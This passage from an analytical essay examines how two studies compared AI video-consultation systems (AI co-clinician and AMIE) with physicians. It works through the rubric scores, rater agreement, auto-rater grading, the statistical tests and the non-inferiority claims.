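Shah and colleagues reply that educators validated global ratings on human trainees, and that AI systems fail differently. In their recordings, the physicians spoke less fluently when they were less confident about a condition. AI co-clinician stayed articulate and professional even when it left out important questions. Hesitation would therefore help a rater spot gaps in a physician's knowledge, but not in the AI's.

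The scores partly support this.

| | PCPs | AI co-clinician | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global: explains professionally | 99% | 90% | 9 |
| Global: management plan | 90% | 82% | 8 |
| Global: list of possible diagnoses | 84% | 73% | 11 |
| Global: past medical history | 93% | 39% | 53 |
| Case-specific: treatment | 88% | 69% | 19 |
| Case-specific: red flags | 87% | 67% | 20 |
| Case-specific: examination | 73% | 51% | 22 |

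The gap between AI co-clinician and the physicians was less than half as large on the global rating for the management plan as on the case-specific treatment items. But the largest gap in the table was on another global rating, past medical history. Averaged over the 13 global items with published scores, AI co-clinician trailed the physicians by 18.5 points, slightly more than the 16.6 points on the full case-specific rubric, so its weaknesses also showed in the global ratings as a group.

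A simpler explanation for the missed failures is that the global form has no item on red flags or the physical examination. Researchers could test the fluency explanation by having actors read the same transcript aloud, once smoothly and once haltingly. If the smooth version got higher marks for the management plan, fluency would be affecting the raters. Nagda and colleagues, who also used both kinds of score, expect case-specific items to become more useful as systems approach perfect scores on diagnosis.

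### Kendall's tau-b with three systems

To measure agreement, Shah and colleagues used the ten cases that a second resident had replayed. For each case, they compared how the two residents' scores ranked the physicians, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime. Their measure, Kendall's tau-b, counts pairs. Three systems make three pairs, and for each pair the two residents either agree on which did better or disagree:

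τ-b = (C − D) ÷ √[(3 − T₁) × (3 − T₂)]

C is the number of pairs that both residents put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each resident's ranking. If both residents rank the physicians first, AI co-clinician second and GPT-Realtime third, τ-b is 3 ÷ 3 = 1. If the second resident swaps the top two, τ-b is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. Because each case has only three pairs, τ-b for a single case can take only nine values.

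| The two rankings | Possible values of τ-b |
|---|---|
| Neither has a tie | 1, 0.33, −0.33, −1 |
| One resident ties two systems | 0.82, 0, −0.82 |
| Both residents tie two systems | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 |
| Either resident ties all three | Undefined |

Shah and colleagues don't explain how they combined the ten cases, but their figure for the total rubric, 0.915, fits a simple average. Eight cases with perfect agreement, one at 0.816 and one at 0.333 give (8 + 0.816 + 0.333) ÷ 10 = 0.915. If they averaged the cases this way, the residents' rankings matched in eight cases, differed by a tie in one and by one swapped pair in the other.

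The table sets a selection of the agreement figures beside the average scores from the whole study.

| | τ-b | PCPs | AI co-clinician | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-specific total | 0.92 | 85% | 69% | 35% |
| History-taking | 0.88 | 93% | 80% | 48% |
| Red flags | 0.71 | 87% | 67% | 20% |
| Physical examination | 0.71 | 73% | 51% | 18% |
| Triage | 0.55 | 92% | 92% | 55% |
| Global: past medical history | 0.73 | 93% | 39% | 13% |
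| Global: management plan | 0.64 | 90% | 82% | 41% |
| Global: empathy | 0.44 | 93% | 73% | 60% |
| Global: explains clearly | 0.14 | 96% | 83% | 57% |
| Global: addresses concerns | −0.06 | 93% | 81% | 50% |

Large score gaps between systems raise τ-b, because even a careless rater can tell a very good consultation from a very bad one. Suppose each resident's score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. With the average gaps on the total rubric (about 17 and 34 points), two residents would reach a τ-b of about 0.85. If the gaps were a quarter as large and the errors stayed the same, they would reach about 0.22.

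GPT-Realtime's low scores make two of the three pairs easy to rank. If both residents always put it last but ordered AI co-clinician and the physicians at random, they would agree completely half the time (1) and disagree on the top two half the time (0.33), for an average of 0.67. The figures of 0.71 for red flags and examination are barely higher, so the residents could have agreed on little except that GPT-Realtime was worst. A separate agreement figure for AI co-clinician against the physicians would show whether they also agreed on that pair.

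On triage, by contrast, the physicians and AI co-clinician had the same average, so there was often little difference to rank. The 0.55 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the residents judged triage badly.

The low agreement on clarity and the patient's concerns is harder to explain, because the average gaps between systems were similar to those for the management plan, where agreement reached 0.64. If two people ranked three systems at random in ten cases, their average τ-b would usually fall between about −0.4 and 0.4. Six of the 14 global items with published figures are in that range: clarity, structure, comprehensiveness, professionalism, the patient's concerns and the patient's welfare. Shah and colleagues conclude that narrow, behavioural items were more reproducible than broad ratings. But agreement was also high on the global items for family history (0.86) and past medical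 history, so it may depend on whether an item concerns facts or manner.

Agreement on rank is also a poor measure of agreement on scores. If one resident gives the three systems 90%, 70% and 40% and another gives them 60%, 40% and 10%, τ-b is 1, although they are 30 points apart on every system. If one gives 80%, 79% and 40% and the other gives 79%, 80% and 40%, τ-b falls to 0.33, although no score differs by more than a point. Publishing the average difference in points between residents would let readers judge how much to trust a score such as 69%.

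### What changed between the two scores

Shah and colleagues call these figures inter-rater reliability, but the consultation changed along with the rater. A second resident played the patient and scored a new conversation with the AI, which may have asked different questions. For the physicians' consultations, a different physician may have taken the call. If two scores for red flags disagree, the second resident may have marked more strictly or mentioned a symptom unprompted, or the AI may have left out a question.

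Having another physician score the existing recordings could isolate some of this variation, because only the rater would change. If the same resident played the case again with the same AI, most of the difference would come from the AI's new run and the resident's inconsistency.

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, puts a number on each source. It divides the variance in scores (the square of their standard deviation) into parts:

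total variance = V(system) + V(case) + V(actor) + V(rater) + V(residual)

In both AI studies, every system was tested on the same cases, so a hard case lowers every system's score and cancels out when they are compared. The case variance that matters is how much the gaps between systems change from case to case, for instance because an AI handles asthma well and depression badly. Similarly, the actor and rater variances reflect actors who help one system more than another and raters who favour one system. The residual is variation specific to a single call, including differences in the AI's behaviour from run to run.

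The generalizability coefficient, G, is the share of the variance in the systems' average scores that reflects real differences between them:

G = V(system) ÷ [V(system) + V(case)/cases + V(actor)/actors + V(rater)/raters + V(residual)/calls per system]

Neither team has published these variances, so the table uses invented values of 100 for systems, 200 for cases, 40 for actors, 60 for raters and 300 for the residual. It assumes ten actors and one call per case for each system. For 20 cases and ten raters, the error is 200/20 + 40/10 + 60/10 + 300/20 = 35, so G = 100 ÷ 135 = 0.74.

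| Cases | Raters | Error variance | G | Typical error in a system's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 35 | 0.74 | 5.9 points |
| 20 | 20 | 32 | 0.76 | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 0.87 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 20 | 12 | 0.89 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 1 | 69 | 0.59 | 8.3 points |

With these numbers, going from 20 cases to 100 helps far more than doubling the raters, but using a single rater for all 100 cases would be worse than using ten raters for 20 cases. The gap between adding cases and doubling raters would be smaller if the variance from raters were 300 instead of 60. Doubling the raters in the 20-case study would then raise G from 0.63 to 0.69, and moving to 100 cases would raise it to 0.72. Like τ-b, G depends on how much the systems differ. If V(system) were 25, G in the first row would drop to 0.42 with the same errors.

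The co-clinician study can't separate the effects of actors and raters because the same residents did both jobs. In the AMIE video study, one evaluator scored all three versions of each case, which is fair because any harshness applies to all three. But nobody else scored those consultations, so a high score for AMIE could mean that the case suited it or that the evaluator liked its style. Having a second evaluator score just 20 of the 100 cases would add 60 scores and give a first estimate of how much the case and the evaluator each affect the result.

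### Examiners who agree and are wrong

Adding raters helps only if their errors differ. If they all make the same mistake, they will agree and their average rating will still be wrong.

Rogers, Shiels and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Action Assurance*, checked examiners' statements against a record of what students had done. Medical students treated a sick child in virtual reality by choosing actions from menus, so the software logged every action. Four clinical examiners each watched 30 students and described aloud what they saw, then explained their grades. Their grades agreed well, at about 0.65 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but 73 of the 120 assessments contained at least one false statement about the student's actions.

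Half of the 104 errors were descriptions of actions that never took place. The other half were real actions attributed to the wrong person, such as something the carer said being credited to the child. One examiner marked a student down for requesting a lumbar puncture, which the student had never done. Fifty-three of the errors affected a grade. Correcting them would have lowered the pass mark from 46.3% to 45.2% and passed one student who had failed.

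Examiners, then, can also report what they expect, much as AI co-clinician did with rebound tenderness. Virtual-reality menus are an unusual setting, and some of the errors may have been slips of the tongue. But the residents in the co-clinician study had more to keep track of than these examiners, because they had to act during the calls they scored.

Rogers and colleagues also built a system to catch such errors. One model matches the logged actions to the video, and a language model compares the examiner's statements with the result. The system found 77% of the errors, and about 30% of its warnings were false alarms. The researchers want examiners to review the warnings and decide the grade themselves, because a log can show that a student did something but not how well. A medical video call has no log of clicks, so someone would first have to build a comparable record, perhaps from the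 time-stamped evidence tags that Shah and colleagues propose.

### When a model does the marking

Gemini 3 Flash drafted scenes for AMIE's short test clips, played the patient in simulated consultations and graded both kinds of test. AMIE runs on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Clinicians refined the grading instructions for only 200 of the 500 clips. If Gemini wrongly treats a sign as always present in a disease, it might write the sign into a scene, require it in the answer and give AMIE credit for mentioning it.

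Language models acting as judges can also prefer longer answers and answers from their own model, according to research cited in *OASIS* (Shakur, Kang and colleagues, 2026). This matters more in the pilot, where Gemini 3 Flash scored AMIE against physicians, than in comparisons between two versions of AMIE, where both would benefit.

A rough check is to compare the pilot with the main study, in which physicians did the scoring.

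| Whole scoring sheet | Pilot: auto-rater, 20 cases | Main study: physicians, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE (Video) | 80% | 83% |
| AMIE (Text) | 72% | 75% |
| PCPs on video | 69% | 68% |

AMIE (Video) led the physicians by 11 points when Gemini scored and by 15 when people did, so there is no sign here that Gemini's scoring favored AMIE more than people's did. However, the cases were different, and similar averages can hide many disagreements about individual consultations. Running the auto-rater on the main study's 300 consultations would give a direct comparison. Nagda and colleagues warn that the auto-rater's scores vary when it repeats a test and may not match clinicians' scores closely. The team picked the 200 clips with refined instructions at random, so they offer another check. If AMIE's average on them differed clearly from its average on the other 300 clips, the unrefined instructions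 would be suspect.

### Watching or only reading

Models can already mark a transcript well. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, ChatGPT and Gemini each marked 55 history-taking items per consultation. Both reached a kappa of 0.89 with a human rater, which is close to perfect agreement. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (2025) found high agreement on which students needed help but less consistent numerical scores. These tasks suit a text model because a transcript fully records spoken questions, such as those about medicines, though it does not fully record a physical examination.

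An early trial in 2024 showed that a model can appear to assess what happens in a video when it is using only the transcript. In 191 recordings, medical students were supposed to examine a patient's mouth, ears and nose. Researchers asked general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, whether each examination had taken place, giving them descriptions of still frames, the transcript or both. Agreement with human raters ranged from 26% to 83% and was generally highest with the transcript alone.

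They relied heavily on what students announced. Whenever a student said something like "take a look at your ear", the human raters had given credit for the ear examination. Such a phrase shows what the student meant to do, but not whether they did it properly. Even the 83% is unimpressive, because students had done the three examinations 94%, 75% and 81% of the time, so a grader that always answered "yes" would have scored about the same.

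Models have improved a great deal since then, and some now grade examinations routinely. Shakur and colleagues describe OASIS, a platform that has processed more than 7,000 student encounters at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas since 2023. It can send Gemini the full video and a transcript, and staff review every score before it becomes final. In one recent use, agreement was higher between the model and human raters (a kappa of 0.83) than between the human raters themselves (0.73). Shakur and colleagues present these figures as observations from everyday use, not controlled measurements.

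Those figures don't show how much the model relied on the video. A grader with both video and transcript could base most of its answers on the transcript, and agreement with human raters doesn't guarantee accuracy if the raters make the errors that Rogers and colleagues found. Shakur and colleagues caution that full video and a handful of frames are different test conditions, so a score from one doesn't apply to the other. *Physical Examination Identification in Medical Education Videos* still describes video-based OSCEs as challenging to automate.

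Getting the same score from an auto-rater several times doesn't validate it either. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably but Fail to Detect...*, Mushtaq, Alsafi and Brady (2026) had models score photographs of stitches that five trainee eye surgeons made before and after a course. The models gave repeatable scores but did not detect the improvement from training. This was a small pilot with ten photographs.

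Guided examinations make it especially easy for an auto-rater to score the transcript instead of the video, because an agent on a call has to say every instruction aloud. The transcript of an empty-can test will contain the right phrases whether Chris lifts his arm correctly, lifts the wrong arm or doesn't move at all. Researchers could record all three versions with identical words and give them to the auto-rater. If all three get the same examination score, the auto-rater is relying on the transcript.

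## Comparing the AI with physicians

Rubric scores have weaknesses, but they are still the main evidence on whether an AI conducts consultations as well as a physician does, and the two studies had opposite results.

| Study | Clinician | Overall case-specific score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-clinician study (May) | PCPs | 85% | 81–89% |
| | AI co-clinician | 69% | 64–74% |
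| | GPT-Realtime | 35% | 28–41% |
| | AI co-clinician without its Planner | 25% | 20–30% |
| AMIE video study (August) | AMIE (Video) | 83% | 81–86% |
| | AMIE (Text) | 75% | 72–78% |
| | PCPs on video | 68% | 64–72% |

The May figures are means from an appendix table. Shah and colleagues call some of them medians in their main text, but the triage score of 91.67% can't be a median. Judging by the published figures, each of the 30 consultations seems to have scored 0%, 50% or 100% on triage, so the median could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

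The physicians' lead in May was fairly consistent. Shah and colleagues compared the physicians with AI co-clinician on each of the seven domains in each of the 20 cases. The physicians did better in 72 of the 140 comparisons, AI co-clinician did better in 19, and 49 were ties.

Between May and August, the gap went from 17 points in the physicians' favour to 15 points in the AI's, a swing of 32 points. The AI's score was 14 points higher in August and the physicians' score was 17 points lower. More than half of the swing comes from the physicians' lower score, which does not reflect a general decline in doctors' skill over those three months.

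### What changed between May and August

| | May | August |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Architecture | Talker and Planner, working in sequence | Talker, Planner and Perception agent, working in parallel |
| Cases | 20, chosen because seeing or hearing the patient was critical | 100, covering a wider range of complaints |
| Physicians | Three academic internists | Ten, mostly family physicians |
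| Actors | Residents | Professionals |
| Raters | The resident who had just played the patient | Physicians watching a recording |
| Rubric | Seven domains, including triage and red flags | Five domains, with neither scored separately |
| Basis for the score | The call | The call and a questionnaire filled in afterwards |

Only the first two rows describe the AI. Any of the other factors could have changed the gap, but they all changed together, so the scores can't show how much each one mattered.

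There is separate evidence that the AI improved. Nagda and colleagues repeated the May design on its original 20 cases, with a simulated patient and a newer Gemini model, and found that AMIE (Video) did substantially better. The comparison used the same cases and auto-rater for both systems, but it included no physicians, so it can't show whether the AI improved enough to overtake them.

AMIE (Text)'s result is a reason to doubt that better video processing explains the reversal. The system led the physicians by 7 points without seeing or hearing the patient, so nearly half of AMIE (Video)'s 15-point lead did not require video.

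The published figures also make it unlikely that the August rubric favoured the AI by giving its weak areas fewer points. In the gastritis case, history-taking is worth 30% of the points, examination, reasoning and treatment are worth 20% each, and communication is worth 10%. These weights reproduce all three overall scores in August, so the other cases probably use them too. Applied to the domain scores from May, they give the physicians 87% and AI co-clinician 71%, which is still a gap of 17 points.

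The physicians themselves, the cases and the wording of the items are more likely explanations for the physicians' 68% than harsh evaluators, since an auto-rater gave the physicians 69% in the pilot.

### The physicians

The three physicians in May worked at the two academic centres that wrote the cases. They didn't know the diagnoses, but they knew the researchers would compare them with AI. People often perform better than usual when they know someone is assessing them, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Shah and colleagues warn that this effect may have raised the physicians' scores above their everyday level, and they describe the three as a narrow sample.

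The August physicians also knew they were taking part in a study, so being observed can't alone explain why they scored lower. Doctors who know their competitor is an AI may try even harder, but Nagda and colleagues don't report what they told the physicians.

The ten physicians in August had an average of 4.5 years' experience after residency, with a range of one to nine. The evaluators who scored them averaged 15 years. The researchers chose the physicians partly for their experience of urgent care or telemedicine. Nagda and colleagues call the group broadly representative of US primary care physicians. That may be true of their degrees and specialties, but the group includes no one with ten or more years' experience, and a medical career can last more than 30.

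"Expert-level" in the paper's title therefore means performing at least as well as fairly early-career physicians who earned 68% of the points. More experienced doctors might not have scored higher on a checklist that gives points for thoroughness. If a few of the evaluators had also served as consulting physicians, the study would have shown whether experience made a difference.

Unfamiliarity with guided examination probably lowered the physicians' scores, but it can explain only part of the gap. Physicians scored 47% on perception and examination, compared with AMIE's 74%. That domain is worth a fifth of the points, so matching AMIE on it would have raised the physicians' total by about 5 points, to 73%, which is still 10 points below AMIE's.

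AMIE's developers had also prepared it for this kind of test, though the cases were new to it. They used simulated consultations, scored with case-specific rubrics, to guide its instructions, and they name proactive examination and complete history-taking as major areas of focus. Both earn points on the August scoring sheets. The physicians got used to the video interface during the pilot, but Nagda and colleagues don't mention showing them a scoring sheet or giving them feedback. An hour of training in video examination, with a sample sheet, would have made the comparison fairer.

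Hiding the physicians' faces also took away one of their usual ways of building trust, but didn't affect the AI, which had no face. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the physicians' rapport and empathy. The study could have measured the effect by letting half of the physicians keep their cameras on.

### The Planner and GPT-Realtime

AI co-clinician scored 69% and GPT-Realtime 35%, but only AI co-clinician had a second agent, the Planner, to plan the consultation. AI co-clinician without its Planner is a closer comparison, and it scored 25%. GPT-Realtime did better than this version in six of the seven domains, all except triage, even though it had to request still frames to see anything.

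Shah and colleagues don't report a statistical test of that difference, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Still, nothing in these scores suggests that Google's Talker was better than OpenAI's model when each worked alone. Google's advantage came with the Planner, which added 44 points. Giving GPT-Realtime a similar planner would have shown how much of the remaining difference was due to the underlying models.

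The 44 points may also overstate what a planner contributes in general, because the developers designed the Talker to work with a Planner, not alone. Shah and colleagues found during development that two agents balanced fluency and reasoning better than a single agent that varied how much it reasoned, but they give no scores for the single agent. In Nagda's simulations, the full AMIE (Video) system scored 16 points more than its Talker alone. This difference may be smaller because the newer Talker needs less help, or because captions describing the visible signs make the simulated cases easier.

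The co-clinician paper's abstract reports that AI co-clinician significantly outperformed GPT-Realtime on all the general criteria, but its results section reports that the difference on empathy was not significant. The version of GPT-Realtime tested dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT Realtime 2, so the 35% is a poor guide to what OpenAI's current models can do.

None of the AI systems in May lost points for technical failures. Shah and colleagues repeated five AI consultations after problems such as timeouts (their results section mentions four repeats). In practice, a patient with chest pain might not call back after a failed call. If two of the failed calls had been with AI co-clinician and had scored zero, its average would have been 64% instead of 69%.

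AMIE's written answers in August went through extra drafts, which may have given it another advantage, since physicians might also have improved their answers with several attempts. Researchers could test this by scoring the final version of the list of possible diagnoses that AMIE's Planner keeps during the call. If the correct diagnosis came first on that list in far fewer than the reported 91% of cases, the extra drafts would account for some of AMIE's lead over the physicians, who scored 77%.

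### Voices and silences

In May, the residents knew when they were scoring a physician, and they may have known the physician personally, since both came from the same two centres. The physicians were attendings, the senior doctors who supervise residents, and a resident might hesitate to give a supervisor a 0 for missing a red flag. Shah and colleagues don't report whether any residents had worked with the physicians they scored. The physicians received 99% for professionalism but only 73% for examination, so any deference did not extend to every item.

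Nagda and colleagues mention no such connection for the August evaluators, but AMIE's synthetic voice revealed that it was an AI. Evaluators' opinions of AI might therefore have raised or lowered its scores. To test this, researchers could convert the clinician's speech in some of the recordings to the same synthetic voice, trim the silences and have new evaluators score them. A change in AMIE's lead would suggest that the voice or the pauses had influenced the original scores.

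Pauses before replies can reveal that a speaker is an AI as easily as its voice can. The May design's delay of 21.4 seconds per turn, compared with 2.6 for AMIE (Video), comes from Nagda's simulated rerun with a newer model, not from the live calls in May. Shah and colleagues describe their system as low-latency but give no measurement.

If the live delays had been close to 21 seconds, a call with 20 replies would have included about seven minutes of waiting, compared with less than one minute with AMIE (Video). Seven minutes of waiting could annoy a patient whatever the AI said, so slow replies may explain some of AI co-clinician's 20-point deficit on empathy. Publishing the delays from the May recordings would show how long the residents waited.

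### Regression and rank tests

Shah and colleagues compared the clinicians using linear regression, which splits each score into parts:

score = average for that clinician + adjustment for the case + adjustment for the actor + unexplained variation

If the depression case is hard enough to lower everyone's score by 15 points, the case adjustment accounts for those 15 points. The actor adjustment does the same for a resident who marks strictly. Each resident who played a case did so once in every arm, so these adjustments don't change the estimated gap, which is 68.78 − 85.34 = −16.56 points. They make the estimate more precise by removing variation between cases and between actors.

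The team compared AI co-clinician with the physicians on about 20 scores and doesn't describe correcting for the number of tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 tests at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A result just below p = 0.05 therefore deserves some doubt, though this is not a serious problem for the large gaps.

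Nagda and colleagues first used a Friedman test to check for any difference among the three arms. They then compared pairs of arms with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within cases by size. Suppose AMIE and a physician each see five patients:

| Case | AMIE's score minus the physician's | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | 4 |
| B | +15 | 3 |
| C | −5 | 1 |
| D | +10 | 2 |
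| E | +30 | 5 |

The ranks of the positive differences add up to 14, and the only negative difference has rank 1. If AMIE and the physician were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Four of them split the ranks at least this unevenly, so p = 4 ÷ 32 = 0.125. Five cases are too few to be convincing, even when AMIE scores higher in four of them. With the real 100 cases, the test gave p = 1.32 × 10⁻⁹ for the overall score.

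Nagda and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to correct for making dozens of comparisons. The method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. In its basic form, it multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides by the p-value's rank, with the smallest ranked first. In a set of 40 tests, a p-value of 0.02 that ranks 20th becomes 0.02 × 40 ÷ 20 = 0.04. After this correction, the actors' ratings of AMIE (Video) and the physicians differed significantly on only two items, assessing the condition and explaining it (both p = 0.045).

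Neither team's method allows for the choice of physicians. The tests and confidence intervals treat consultations or cases as the sample, but a claim about physicians in general also depends on how many physicians took part. Suppose that physicians' true average scores vary with a standard deviation of 8 points (an invented figure). The margin of error from this source alone would be:

1.96 × 8 ÷ √3 = 9 points with three physicians

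1.96 × 8 ÷ √10 = 5 points with ten physicians

Even with the very small p-value in August, ten other physicians might therefore have scored noticeably higher or lower. By this estimate, a different choice of physicians alone would probably not reverse either result, but it could easily change the size of the gap. Both teams could check this by publishing each physician's average.

### "Non-inferior" without a margin

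AI co-clinician scored 75% on communication and counselling, and the physicians scored 92%. Shah and colleagues call the AI "statistically non-inferior" here, apparently because the 17-point difference was not significant. But a non-significant result can mean that the study was too small to measure the difference precisely.

To show non-inferiority, researchers choose a margin, the largest deficit they would accept, and calculate a confidence interval for the AI's score minus the physicians' score. If the margin is 10 points, the whole interval has to lie above −10. An interval from −6 to +4 would pass and one from −14 to +4 would fail, although neither difference is statistically significant.

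Shah and colleagues state no margin and don't give the interval for this difference, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Dividing the width of each group's interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of 6.4 points for the AI and 4.7 for the physicians. Treating the two groups as independent:

standard error of the difference = √(6.4² + 4.7²) = 7.9

95% interval = −16.7 ± (1.96 × 7.9), or about −32 to −1

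By this estimate, the AI was between 1 and 32 points worse. The study's regression assumes the same unexplained variation in all four arms, although scores varied more in the two low-scoring ones. Using the arms' average variation widens the interval to between about 36 points worse and 2 points better, which would explain why the difference was not significant. Either way, the AI would count as non-inferior only if a deficit of more than 30 points were acceptable.

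A convincing test would need far more consultations. If the AI and the physicians were truly equal and scores varied as much as they did in May, about 150 consultations per arm, compared with the study's 30, would give an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point margin. The researchers would also need to choose the margin before seeing the scores and justify it clinically. Ten points might be tolerable for clarity of explanation but far too generous for sending emergencies to hospital.

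AI co-clinician and the physicians both averaged 91.67% on triage, but this doesn't establish that they are equivalent, because the same rough calculation gives an interval of about −11 to +11 points for the difference. The result is good evidence that the AI isn't far worse than the physicians, but it doesn't rule out a smaller deficit that would matter to patients.

Descriptions of the August study show the opposite error, treating a non-significant difference as a preference. Nagda and colleagues write in their abstract that the actors preferred the physicians for rapport and partnership building. Palepu and Schaekermann write that the actors rated AMIE (Video) favourably on rapport compared with the physicians. AMIE scored 81% for building rapport and the physicians scored 82%, which supports neither claim. The physicians led by more on partnership building, 74% to 66%, but this difference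 was not significant either.

### Evidence from outside the two studies

Press coverage can make the video result sound better than it was. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* covers two different evaluations. The headline refers to one in which physicians rated AI systems' responses to realistic general practice scenarios without knowing which system had produced them. The other used simulated consultations, and its OpenAI comparator was GPT-Realtime, not GPT-5.4. The Decoder reports that experienced doctors still outperformed Google's system in these consultations, especially on warning signs and physical examination.

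*Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced in October that *The Lancet* had published the Boston clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues. The study has now been peer reviewed, but it tested AMIE by text chat and involved Google researchers, so it is not an independent test of video consultations. Google and the telehealth company Included Health are also running a nationwide randomised study of AI in virtual care.

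The voice-system tests by Bartelds and colleagues come from outside Google but don't compare AI with physicians. Outsiders would find either study's comparison with physicians hard to repeat. Neither team has released its code, citing the safety risks of unmonitored medical use, and Nagda and colleagues are withholding the actors' recordings for privacy. Both teams could still publish anonymised scores for every consultation, with an identifier for each case, actor, rater and physician. Other researchers could then recalculate the intervals and see whether one or two physicians account for much of the gap. To test the systems, an outside group would need access through Google, as well as its own cases, physicians and raters.
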